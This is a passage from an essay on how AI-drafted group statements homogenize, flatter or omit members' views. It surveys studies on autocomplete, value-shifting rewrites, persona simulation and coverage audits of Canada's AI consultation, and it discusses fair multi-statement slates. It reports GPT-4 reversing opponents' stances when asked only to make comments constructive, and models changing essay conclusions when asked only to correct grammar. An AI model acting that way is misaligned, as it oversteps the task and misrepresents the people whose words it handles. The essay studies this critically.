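Someone may object that good leaders and writers have always changed the groups they describe. At Gettysburg in 1863, Abraham Lincoln called the United States a nation "dedicated to the proposition that all men are created equal". The Constitution had protected slavery, and a Chicago newspaper accused Lincoln of misrepresenting what the founders stood for. The historian Garry Wills argues in *Lincoln at Gettysburg* (1992) that the speech changed how Americans understood their founding. Few people now wish that Lincoln had described the nation's values more accurately, and a group can't improve unless people can persuade it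 to adopt better values.

The objection is right that persuasion isn't a fault in itself, but presenting a proposal as a report is. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If his list doesn't match the basket, the shopper should change what is in the basket, whereas the detective should change his list.

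"We stay open to new people" could be a report or a proposal. As a report, it conflicts with the lettings record, so the secretary should change the sentence. As a proposal, it gives the board a reason to change how it lets flats. Without a label, the board can avoid both changes by telling applicants that the sentence describes the building and critics that it is an aspiration.

Labels also let people argue back. Lincoln's audience knew that a president was urging them towards something, but members who receive "a summary of your replies" have no reason to think anyone is urging them towards anything.

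However, a label won't stop a text from persuading people. Warnings didn't prevent this in the experiments on writing assistants, and even accurate reports can persuade. In 2007 Wesley Schultz and colleagues told households in a Californian town how their electricity use compared with their neighbours', and those who had used less than average began to use more. A true sentence such as "most of us put newcomers first" might likewise persuade some of those who don't.

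A label can remind the board that members who approve a proposal are adopting a value they may not have held before. A report should also have a date, as in "In March, before anyone had read a draft, 36 of our 90 members put newcomers first."

### Measuring before and after

To find out whether a draft has changed members' views, the secretary has to record those views before anyone reads it. Members would privately answer a few questions that set one value against another, then answer them again after reading the draft and once more some weeks later. Half the members, chosen at random, should wait to see the draft, because news, gossip, or the questions themselves can also change views.

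Suppose the numbers who put newcomers first are as follows:

| Members | Before | Same evening | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 who read the draft | 18 | 32 | 21 |
| 45 who wait | 18 | 19 | 19 |

That evening, the number rose by 14 among readers and by one among those who waited, so the draft changed about 13 readers' answers. Six weeks later, the rise was three among readers and one among those who waited, a difference that could easily be chance.

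In this case, "most of us put newcomers first" would have been true of the readers for one evening. If the number had stayed at about 32, the cooperative could have reported the new view, with its date, and acknowledged that the draft helped produce it. Even a lasting change may be based on a mistake, so the secretary should check any factual claims in the draft.

Some of the members still waiting to read the draft may hear from neighbours what it says, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. The cooperative can reduce this problem by choosing the first readers by whole staircase rather than individually, though chance would then affect the result more.

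### Adding unwelcome truths

Flattery needs a different test, in which members judge some sentences that are true but unwelcome and others that are pleasant but false. The secretary uses the minutes and accounts to write several sentences of each kind, then asks members to mark each one true, false or "don't know". The percentages below are invented.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Members who mark it true |
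|---|---|---|
| True and welcome | Members repaired the roof themselves. | 92% |
| True and unwelcome | Relatives got eight of our last ten flats. | 60% |
| False and welcome | Nobody has ever left owing rent. | 75% |
| False and unwelcome | The board met only twice last year. | 20% |

On average, members accept 76% of the true sentences and 47.5% of the false ones, so being true adds 28.5 points. They accept 83.5% of the welcome sentences and 40% of the unwelcome ones, so being welcome adds 43.5 points. A board with these results should give little weight to members' approval of a flattering paragraph.

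Some members won't know the facts and will guess in favour of the building they like. This is an honest mistake, but that doesn't make their approval more reliable. The secretary should tell members before the test that some sentences are false, and afterwards which ones, so that the test doesn't start rumours about the rent.

The draft should also include at least one unwelcome truth. Since people take criticism better from insiders, a few respected members could check the sentence and sign it. Anyone who wants to remove it would have to say whether they think it is false or would just prefer not to publish it. If they think it is false, the secretary would check the lettings record again. Members can legitimately choose to leave it off a welcome page for the other reason, but the minutes should record that choice.

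## How AI-written descriptions make groups sound alike

Several housing cooperatives may all say on their websites that their members look after one another, respect differences and welcome new ideas. These claims may all be true, but if members of one cooperative value their founders' customs and members of another rewrite their rules every year, the statements are more alike than the groups are. This is homogenization between groups, and it can happen even when each statement fairly reports its own group's disagreements.

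Statements can converge in style, in stated values or in stance. Two cooperatives share a style if both websites now say "mutual support" where they once said "minding the stairs". They share stated values if both texts emphasise care and openness, even though one group puts tradition first. They share a stance if both texts state the same position on subletting, or avoid the subject, when one group would ban it and the other would allow it. If only the style converges, an applicant misses little more than local detail, but a false match in stance could lead someone to join the wrong cooperative.

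*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) attributes part of this similarity to how models write. Models predict likely words, which favours common expressions over rare ones, and the common expressions in their training text come disproportionately from English-speaking and wealthier people. Groups with little else in common also use the same few models.

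### Losing the marks of a group's style

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied how autocomplete affected the writing of 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and drafted an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

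The researchers scored how similar each Indian's text was to each American's on the same topic, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. They also trained a program to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy was 90.6% on unaided texts and 83.5% on assisted ones. On the emails alone, it dropped from 82.9% to 60%, compared with about 55% for always guessing the larger group.

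Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because errors fell by a similar amount in both countries. The suggestions moved Indians towards the way Americans naturally write more than the reverse, and the first festival the model suggested was always Christmas. One Indian who wrote unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but also family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", details that would describe Christmas just as well.

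Rewriting a finished text has a similar effect. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) used texts by people whose age, politics and other traits were known. The researchers had three models polish the texts, then tested how well programs trained on the originals could identify the writers' traits from the polished versions. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and reflect both how often a program's labels were right and how many true cases it found.

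| Trait | Chance | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Political party | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Moral values | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The programs lost almost all their advantage over chance in predicting age, but kept more than half of it for gender and party. In their new mistakes, they more often took the writers for older people, men and Democrats. Some of the drop may come from the programs' unfamiliarity with polished prose, and a program trained on rewritten texts might find cues that these missed.

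The models largely preserved the texts' meaning, so a group could reasonably accept this loss of distinctive style in exchange for clearer writing. The loss matters more to a group whose way of speaking is part of its identity, such as a congregation with its own idiom.

AI also makes writing more alike outside experiments. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that access to a built-in AI writing tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23%. Petitions are more like group statements than essays about food are, because petition writers usually hope to speak for other people.

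### Rewriting that changes the values

*LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2026) found that rewriting people's comments with an LLM changed their content as well as their style. The study had 465 participants from India and the United States. Of these, 234 each wrote a comment on a hostile online discussion of either same-sex marriage or Islam. GPT-4, which was told the writer's country and position, then rewrote each comment to be constructive, meaning respectful, factual and balanced. Another 51 people wrote two comments each and directed the rewriting themselves, which brought the total to 336 pairs of original and rewritten comments.

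GPT-4 also labelled the values in each text according to Schwartz's list, and two of the researchers checked and corrected the labels. Five values changed significantly as a share of all labels:

| Value | People's comments | GPT-4's rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 29.6% | 42.7% |
| Benevolence | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Security | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% |

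The rewrites were about a quarter longer, but extra sentences alone wouldn't have halved tradition's share, so GPT-4 must have removed some of what people wrote.

The change was largest for opponents of same-sex marriage. Universalism made up 16.9% of the values in their own comments, 14 points below the average for that discussion. In the rewrites it made up 44.5%, one point above the average, so this value alone no longer distinguished the opponents' comments from the others.

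One Indian participant objected that legal same-sex marriage would affect "the heritages but also the culture of India". GPT-4's version said that it "wouldn't necessarily impact India's culture or heritage" and defended equal legal rights. The researchers found that when the values in an opponent's comment changed, the stance also moved towards neutrality or support in 91% of cases, while supporters' comments kept their stance.

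Another 180 people then chose whether the human or rewritten version of a comment was closer to their own values, without knowing which was which. They saw only comments by people from their own country who shared their position. Overall, they chose the rewrite about 60% of the time, but the result depended on their position. American supporters of same-sex marriage chose the rewrite 68.4% of the time, while American opponents chose the human text 56.9% of the time. Indian opponents also chose the human text more often, but only 52.5% of the time. On Islam, American supporters chose the rewrite 75% of the time, and American opponents chose the human text 53% of the time. Indians who opposed Islam had no significant preference.

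The opponents were therefore closer to evenly split on the rewrite than to rejecting it overwhelmingly. A congregation with both camps could still adopt it by a comfortable majority, and a traditional congregation could end up with nearly the same text as a liberal one.

Shahid and colleagues tested only two topics and one model, GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Some comments were also so hostile that nobody could have made them respectful without changing their content. But a person can politely argue that marriage should follow tradition, so asking GPT-4 for a constructive comment didn't require it to argue the opposite.

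### Drifting towards the same conclusion

Using AI can make a text more neutral even when no vulnerable group is involved. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who had the chatbot write much of the text than among people without one. These heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with their essays as the other participants were with theirs.

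People chose how much to use the chatbot, so those with no firm opinion may have relied on it most. A second experiment avoided this problem by using 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. Experts had commented on each essay and the students had revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same essays and comments to models from three companies. The students made small changes that went in many directions, while the models made larger changes that all went in roughly the same direction, away from anything the students had written. Sometimes a model changed an essay's conclusion when asked only to correct the grammar.

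Two cooperatives therefore can't count on sounding different just because one uses Claude and the other Gemini. Using the chatbot less did help. People who consulted it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people who had no chatbot.

### Describing a group from its label

The people in these experiments gave the model a text or the start of one. A model that receives only a group's name can make a different mistake, which is to understate how much the group's members differ. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from 3,200 people with those of four 2023 models told to speak as a member of one of 16 American identity groups, such as Black women or people with impaired vision. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of the group's real members. When GPT-4 answered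 a question a hundred times, its answers typically covered only three of five possible positions.

Some answers also resembled outsiders' impressions more than members' accounts. When GPT-4 was told to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this to outsiders' writing in the training text, and they attribute the lack of variety to training that rewards the most likely answer. Making the models' word choices more random didn't fix the lack of variety, because GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they were as varied as people's.

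This flattening reduces differences within a group and may exaggerate differences between groups. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.1, predict how 1,000 people had answered an international values survey. When the models were given only demographic labels, such as age and education, five of the seven made groups more different than they really were. When they were given a conversation with the person instead, five of the seven made groups too similar. Most of these conversations were AI-generated, so real ones might give different results.

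If the cooperative's secretary tells a chatbot only that this is the old dockworkers' building, it may produce a stereotype of dockworkers. If the secretary gives it 90 members' replies, it is more likely to produce a paragraph that would also fit the building next door. Longer conversations can also lose detail. In *GroupEnvoy* (2026), an AI agent spoke for a group to outsiders, and as the conversation went on, it mentioned fewer individual details and more collective opinions.

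### What happens with repeated use

A cooperative that uses a chatbot for its newsletter, its letters and its notices may start to write like the chatbot without help. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model this process mathematically. In each round, writers move part of the way from their current style towards a mixture of the style they prefer and the assistant's:

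new style = (1 − *α*) × current style + *α* × [(1 − *λ*) × preferred style + *λ* × assistant's style]

Here *α* is how quickly writers adapt and *λ* is how strongly they conform to the assistant. The assistant may stay the same, or its developers may retrain it on what people write. A personalised assistant learns from both its own user and everyone else:

assistant's new style = *ρ* × its user's style + (1 − *ρ*) × everyone's average style

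A higher *ρ* means more personalisation. If *ρ* is zero, everyone in effect shares one retrained assistant. (The full model also lets the assistant keep some of its previous style, which affects the speed of change but not the end state.)

Suppose the dockworkers' building prefers a local phrase to a stock one 80% of the time, and another cooperative does so 20% of the time. The assistant starts at 10%. With *α* and *λ* both at 0.5, and *ρ* at 0.8 for the personalised assistants, the gap between the two cooperatives changes as follows:

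| Assistant | Gap at start | After one round | After two rounds | End state | Final use of local phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and fixed | 60 points | 45 | 37.5 | 30 | 45% and 15% |
| Shared and retrained | 60 points | 45 | 37.5 | 30 | 65% and 35% |
| Personalised | 60 points | 45 | 46.5 | 50 | 75% and 25% |

With either shared assistant, the final gap is the original gap multiplied by 1 − *λ*. Retraining changes the style the groups converge on, but not how close they end up. With personalised assistants, the multiplier is (1 − *λ*)/(1 − *ρλ*), which here is 0.5/0.6, or five-sixths. Full personalisation would preserve the whole gap. In the researchers' simulation of 100 writers, the final diversity score was about 0.057 with no personalisation and 0.171 with full personalisation.

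The model covers only style, and nobody has yet fitted it to real writing. Its conclusions also depend heavily on *λ*. If groups barely conform, their choice of assistant makes little difference.

Thejaswi and colleagues also consider writers who choose how much to conform. Under their assumptions, if others value distinctiveness, writers who conform at all do so more than is best for everyone, because each gains from being easy to read but ignores the contrast that others lose. A cooperative that switches to stock phrases might likewise look more professional but make it harder for applicants to see what is special about its neighbours. Convergence is convenient when nobody values distinctiveness. For example, applicants would probably be glad if every building described its deposit in the same words.

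### Whether the common ground is real

Perhaps the statements are alike because people hold similar values. In 2001, Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported that people in most nations ranked benevolence, universalism and self-direction among their most important values, and power among the least important. The Indians and Americans in the autocomplete experiment differed significantly on eight of Schwartz's ten values, but not on benevolence or self-direction. If two cooperatives' statements both mention looking after neighbours, both may well be accurate. The members may even benefit from seeing how much they share with people they thought were different.

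This is a good defence of a statement that mentions a shared value, but a weaker defence of one that gives every group the same priorities.

It also can't justify all the changes in Shahid and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 may have brought out a concern that opponents of same-sex marriage really had, since they expressed some universalism in their own comments and many chose the rewrites as closer to their values. But a rewrite that reverses someone's conclusion doesn't reveal common ground with the other side.

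If two groups share values, that should be visible before a model writes anything. If members of both cooperatives put openness first in a private survey, similar statements are accurate. If only one group does, the model or its instructions probably supplied the similarity. The secretary can check by giving the chatbot the same instructions and invented replies from a building whose members put tradition first. If the new paragraph still puts openness first, the real statement's emphasis on openness is poor evidence of what the members value.

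### Comparing statements with survey answers

A more systematic check is to compare how similar the statements are with how similar the groups' own answers are. It needs several groups, and the ten cooperatives in the line-up test would do:

1. Before seeing any draft, members of each cooperative privately divide 100 points among a list of values. The secretary averages the points for each building.
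2. The same chatbot writes a statement for each cooperative from its members' replies.
3. Readers who don't know which building a statement describes divide 100 points among the same values, according to what the text emphasises.
4. For each pair of cooperatives, the secretary adds up the differences in points, once for the members' answers and once for the statements.
5. The average difference between statements, divided by the average difference between members' answers, gives a ratio.

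A ratio of 1 means the statements are as far apart as the groups. A ratio below 1 indicates homogenization, and one above 1 indicates exaggeration. Zhong and colleagues used a similar ratio to detect both.

With three cooperatives and three values, the invented results might be:

| Cooperative | Members' points for openness, tradition, care | Statement's points for openness, tradition, care |
|---|---|---|
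| Dockworkers' building | 30, 40, 30 | 40, 20, 40 |
| Mill | 50, 20, 30 | 44, 16, 40 |
| Hillside | 20, 50, 30 | 38, 22, 40 |

The members' answers differ by 40 points between the dockworkers' building and Mill, 20 between the dockworkers' building and Hillside, and 60 between Mill and Hillside. The corresponding statements differ by only 8, 4 and 12 points, one-fifth as much in each case. Members of two of the buildings also put tradition above openness, but all three statements put openness first.

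A correlation would not have revealed this, because the statements still correctly show which buildings are most alike. *The Culture Within* (2026) used correlations to compare how three models represent 43 countries with how people there answered the World Values Survey. The correlations, computed over 903 pairs of countries, were between 0.28 and 0.52. They measure how well each model captures which countries resemble each other, but not whether it makes all of them too similar.

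Two comparisons help interpret the ratio. Short, friendly statements by people probably understate differences too, so a few members of each building should write one from the same replies. If the members' statements have a ratio of 0.5 and the chatbot's have a ratio of 0.2, the chatbot has removed differences that people would have kept. Chance can also make groups look more different than they are, especially when few members reply. The secretary can estimate the effect of chance by randomly splitting each building's members in half and comparing the halves. If halves of the same building typically differ by 15 points, a 20-point difference between two buildings is weak evidence that they really differ.

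Scoring the members' written replies the same way would show where the differences disappeared. If the replies already sound alike, members may have used chatbots to write them, or the secretary's question may have been too vague. If the replies differ but the statements don't, the secretary should change the instructions, for example by asking what this group values most and what it would give up for it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that a different prompt could make the same model increase the variety of students' essays instead of reducing it. The secretary would then need to recalculate the ratio, because a chatbot told to make each building distinctive may invent differences that don't exist among the members.

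## Which members a single statement leaves out

A statement can capture what sets the dockworkers' building apart from other cooperatives and still leave out some of the people who live there. Omission within a group occurs when every sentence of a statement is accurate but some members' views are missing. For example, "Most of us want quiet after ten" may be true, but the statement may not mention the eight members who work nights and need quiet in the morning. Checking each sentence against the members' replies would not reveal the omission.

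A short text has to leave something out, so omission isn't always a fault. It matters more when a statement begins with "we", because readers will assume that this includes everyone, and when the same kind of member is repeatedly left out. A statement can also mention a member's subject but not their position. For example, "We have talked a great deal about subletting" doesn't give anyone's view. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities slightly more than their proportional weight, but a statement with a balanced overall stance can still omit a particular member's point.

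### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how close the nearest sentence of a statement comes to what a given member said. To calculate it, a program called an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If each list is drawn as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the texts are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The coverage of member *i* is the highest cosine between that member's text, *e*ᵢ, and any sentence of the statement, *s*ⱼ:

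*c*(*i*) = max over *j* of cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers. This toy version has three, which stand for how much a text is about care, decisions and money.

| Text | Care | Decisions | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: "We look after one another." | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Statement: "We make our decisions together." | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana: "People here help me, and they ask before changing things." | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
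| Ben: "The service charge keeps going up and nobody asked us." | 0 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

All four arrows have a length of 1, so the cosine of two texts is the sum of the products of their numbers. Ana scores 0.8 with the first sentence and 0.6 with the second, so her coverage is 0.8. Ben scores 0 and 0.28, so his coverage is 0.28. The average of 0.54 doesn't show that the statement reflects almost nothing of what Ben wrote. If the secretary added a sentence only about money, Ben's coverage would rise to 0.96 and Ana's would stay the same.

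Embeddings tend to reflect a text's subject more than its position. "Members may sublet" and "members may not sublet" would probably have similar embeddings, so someone who wrote one could get a high coverage score from a statement containing the other.

### Canada's consultation on AI

An audit of Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy applied this measure to thousands of submissions. The government had received more than 64,600 answers from 11,383 people. According to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the department in charge used four language models to sort the answers by topic and sentiment. Human reviewers "validated and refined" the results, and AI generated some of the published report's text. The audit therefore tested the joint work of people and models and can't show which caused an omission.

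*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compares two of the official summaries, each six sentences long, with the English-language submissions behind them: 2,496 on education and skills and 2,757 on safe AI and public trust. Average coverage was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust.

To give these figures a baseline, Mahajan drew six submissions at random in the first version of the paper, from April 2026, treated them as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. Over 2,000 such draws, average coverage was 0.565 for education and 0.579 for trust. The official summaries did 9.1% worse than these random selections for education and 8.0% worse for trust.

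The revised paper no longer supports that conclusion. Its abstract reports that the official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model.

The change in the baseline probably explains the reversal. The April version used whole submissions, each of which combined a person's answers to up to three questions and could be much longer than a sentence of the summary. A whole submission can touch on several subjects and resembles other submissions in form, and both traits would have favoured the random text.

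Doing better than random text is a weak test. In the revised paper, Mahajan also tested passages selected from the submissions, with the same total length as the official summary. He selected the passages using some submissions and tested them on others. These passages improved coverage both on average and for the worst-covered submissions, so the shortness of the official summaries doesn't fully explain what they missed.

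### Whose submissions had low coverage

Both versions of the paper found low coverage among people who criticised educational technology or distrusted technology and its oversight. The April version gives figures for groups of similar submissions, which a language model labelled. A submission counted as having low coverage if it scored more than one standard deviation below the average for its topic.

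| Topic | Group of submissions | Number | Low coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
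| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |

In total, 16.9% of the education submissions and 15.3% of the trust submissions had low coverage. These totals are almost useless for judging the summaries, because about 16% of scores in any bell-shaped distribution fall that far below the average. The differences between groups are more informative.

The gaps in coverage are large, but they don't match dissent exactly. Sceptics about AI in education had above-average coverage, while half of the submissions about transparency and regulation had low coverage. Style seems to matter too. After adjusting for other features of the text, Mahajan estimated that coverage was about 0.04 lower for the shortest fifth of submissions and about 0.02 higher for submissions with assertive language. A member of the cooperative who wrote only "No more cousins" might have low coverage partly because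 the reply is three words long.

Some people had low coverage whatever the topic. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 had low coverage on both, nearly three times as many as expected if the two results were unrelated.

Low coverage is a reason to reread a submission, but it doesn't prove that the summary left it out. In Mahajan's example, a person writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession. A summary that mentions "concerns about job displacement" includes this worry in a milder form, but its wording differs from the original. The official summary on trust included a sentence about strong scepticism, even though most of the distrustful submissions had low coverage.

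Another of the April findings is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. About 77% of the key phrases in the education summary also appeared in submissions, while only 13% of the submissions' key phrases appeared in the summary. Mahajan called this pattern inconsistent with good-faith compression. But the submissions contained 2,272 different key phrases and the summary was six sentences long, so even an honest writer would have had to leave most of them out.

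A summary of a much smaller set of texts can also leave out disagreement. The Canadian government used AI to analyse 32 reports from its expert committee. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) asked two chatbots about the themes and disagreements in the same reports, and observed that the disagreements largely vanish in the government's version. The government published the experts' reports, so readers can check this.

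The cooperative could measure coverage without an embedding model. The secretary would send each member the draft and their own reply, and ask, "Which sentence comes closest to your main point, or do none of them include it?" Suppose 14 of the 90 members answer "none", and nine of those 14 are among the 12 who complained about lettings. The draft then leaves out three-quarters of the members who complained but only five of the other 78. The secretary should add a sentence about lettings, even if the draft is otherwise popular.

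### Asking people whether a summary represents them

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used human ratings to study omission on a larger scale in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They asked 3,000 Americans for written opinions on technology, social media and public policy, with 300 people answering each of ten questions. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries from differently sized sets of these opinions.

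Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion of their own before rating a summary from 1 to 5 on four measures:

- *Representativeness* is how well the summary captures the rater's own opinion.
- *Informativeness* is how much varied and detailed information it gives without repetition.
- *Neutrality* is whether it avoids biased language and keeps a balanced stance.
- *Policy approval* is how suitable the rater thinks it is for making decisions.

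The opinions and ratings form a dataset called DeliberationBank. The raters hadn't written any of the summarized opinions, so representativeness measures how well a summary serves someone with a given view, not whether it correctly reports what a contributor wrote.

Zhu and colleagues then compared 18 language models, using a program trained on the human ratings to score the summaries in place of people. The models' summaries tended to under-represent minority stances. The order in which a model received the opinions also biased its summaries.

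An average rating can hide this kind of omission. If 80 members of the cooperative give a statement 5 for representativeness and 10 give it 1, the average is about 4.6. The secretary should look at the lowest ratings and who gave them.

The secretary can easily check the effect of order by shuffling the members' replies, asking the chatbot for a new statement, and repeating this several times. If the night workers appear in two statements out of five, whether they appear in the published text depends on chance, and the secretary should decide deliberately whether to include them.

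### Writing several statements

If members hold opposing views, no single statement can be close to all of them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes writing a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. Voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates, but here a language model searches among all the statements that anyone could write on the subject.

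For a group of *n* members and a slate of *k* statements, each statement represents *n*/*k* members. The process has four steps:

1. The model looks for a statement that some *n*/*k* members would all rate as highly as possible, judging by the least satisfied of them.
2. It predicts how every member would rate that statement.
3. The process matches the statement to the *n*/*k* members with the highest predicted ratings and removes them from the pool.
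4. It repeats these steps with the remaining members until the slate has *k* statements.

The aim is a standard of fairness called balanced justified representation. A slate meets it if there is a way to match every member to one statement, with *n*/*k* members per statement (rounded up or down), that leaves no group with a certain kind of complaint. A group has such a complaint if all three of these conditions hold:

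- It has at least *n*/*k* members.
- There is some possible statement that all its members would rate at *θ* or higher, where *θ* is any point on the rating scale.
- Every one of them rates the statement they were matched to below *θ*.

Fish and colleagues prove that their process always meets this standard if the model's answers are perfect. In any group of at least *n*/*k* members who could agree on a statement at level *θ*, some member is the first to leave the pool. The whole group was still in the pool when that round began, so the process could have chosen the group's statement. The statement it did choose must have been at least as good for everyone removed in that round, including this member. This member therefore has a statement they rate at *θ* or higher, so the group has no complaint.

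### A cooperative split 50, 30 and 10

Suppose 50 of the cooperative's members would allow subletting if the member makes no profit, 30 would forbid it, and 10 would allow it at any rent. Each member rates a statement of their own position 6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and a statement of either other position 1. They all give 3 to the bland sentence "We try to be fair about subletting."

A slate of three bland sentences would fail the standard. With 90 members and three statements, each statement represents 30 people. The 30 who oppose subletting could object that they all rate "Nobody should sublet" 6 but have only a sentence they rate 3, so the slate must include their position.

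The ten people who would allow any rent are too few to have grounds to object if their position is left out. It must be included only if each statement represents ten people or fewer, which requires at least nine statements.

| Statements on the slate | Members per statement | Guaranteed to the 50 | Guaranteed to the 30 | Guaranteed to the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
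| 3 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

If the process writes three statements, the standard does not settle what the third should say. The process would write one statement for 30 members of the largest bloc and another for the 30 opponents. That leaves the other 20 members of the largest bloc, who would allow subletting without profit, and ten people who would allow any rent. The sentence they would all rate highest is the bland "We try to be fair about subletting", so the smallest bloc would end up with that statement.

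### A trial on abortion

Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion, which divides Americans far more than subletting does. A hundred US residents answered open questions about it, and the process turned their answers into five statements. Three clearly favoured abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

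A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Eighty-four people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it lower than "well".

Much of this success comes from the model's general ability. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, 78 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented. The more elaborate process added six people, a small difference for a sample of 100.

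The trial also shows whom such a slate can leave out. The ordinary GPT-4o slate included a statement that abortion should be a crime in all cases. Five people gave that statement the top rating but gave a lower rating to the one the new process assigned them. A group needed 20 people to have a complaint under the standard, so leaving out these five people's exact position didn't violate it.

The guarantee assumes that the model answers perfectly, which it did not. Its predictions of people's ratings of statements they had already seen were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. It also did poorly at identifying people who could agree with one another, so the researchers used a separate method to group them.

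For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants check the result. In the cooperative, any member could write a rival statement, and everyone would rate both it and the statement assigned to them. A three-statement slate would fail if 30 or more members all gave the rival at least a 5, say, and rated their assigned statement lower. This check doesn't require members to trust the chatbot's predictions.

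### Dividing up the words

Nine statements would be a lot to read, and five of them would express the same position on subletting. A better solution, from a sequel to the original paper (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), is to limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements. Each member gets an equal share of the words, and a group can pool its shares to include a statement.

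If the cooperative allows 180 words for its 90 members, each member controls two words. The bloc of 50 gets 100 words, the bloc of 30 gets 60, and the bloc of ten gets 20. The smallest bloc no longer has to wait for a ninth statement, because 20 words are enough for "Ten of us think that members should be free to sublet their flats at any price a tenant will pay."

The length given to each view also shows readers how common it is. Boehmer and colleagues describe a group in which nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A slate that gives each side one short statement includes everyone but suggests an even split. Their standard requires the majority opinion to fill nine-tenths of the space.

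They also prove how far the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If the statements it writes win only half as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group may have to be twice as large before the guarantee protects it, so it would need 20 members instead of ten for a 20-word statement. If the predicted ratings can also be wrong by one point in either direction, a protected group may get a statement up to two points worse than one it could have had. The first kind of mistake can hurt small minorities most, since they may then be too small to earn any words.

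Boehmer and colleagues tested the method on patients' reviews of medicines and on suggestions from 41 people for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. For Bowling Green, the method's slate averaged 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a proportional slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single request. But GPT-4o also did the scoring, because the researchers couldn't ask the original writers, who might have disagreed with its scores.

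### Whether a slate is only a poll

Members could fairly complain that they asked for a statement of who they are, and that a slate, which lists positions with numbers attached, looks like an opinion poll. On Gilbert's account, a group's commitment is a single position that its members uphold together, so a congregation with three incompatible creeds might be better described as three congregations.

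This complaint is convincing for a statement of commitments. If the cooperative has voted to forbid subletting, the rule binds all 90 members, including the 60 who would prefer a different one. A slate that presented the three positions as equally open would mislead an applicant who hoped to sublet. Like many courts, the cooperative could issue one binding decision and publish the dissents with it.

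It is much less convincing for a statement of what members currently think. If they are split 50, 30 and 10, the statement should report that split, which a single sentence beginning "we believe" would hide. A slate also avoids the discursive dilemma, since each bloc's statement only has to be consistent with itself. The options on a slate come from what members wrote, whereas in an ordinary poll the pollster writes them beforehand. A slate can therefore include a position that several people share but none had put into words.

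Slates also have drawbacks. Matching each person to one statement treats that person as belonging to only one camp, although a member might side with the 50 on subletting and with the 30 on almost everything else. Separate statements can also make a group look more divided than it is. If all 90 members want to keep the founders' supper, each bloc's statement would have to use some of its words to say so, or the slate would leave it out. The participants in the abortion trial never discussed the subject with one another, so their slate described opinion before any debate, as most polls do.

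The cooperative can avoid some of these costs by using a slate only where its members disagree:

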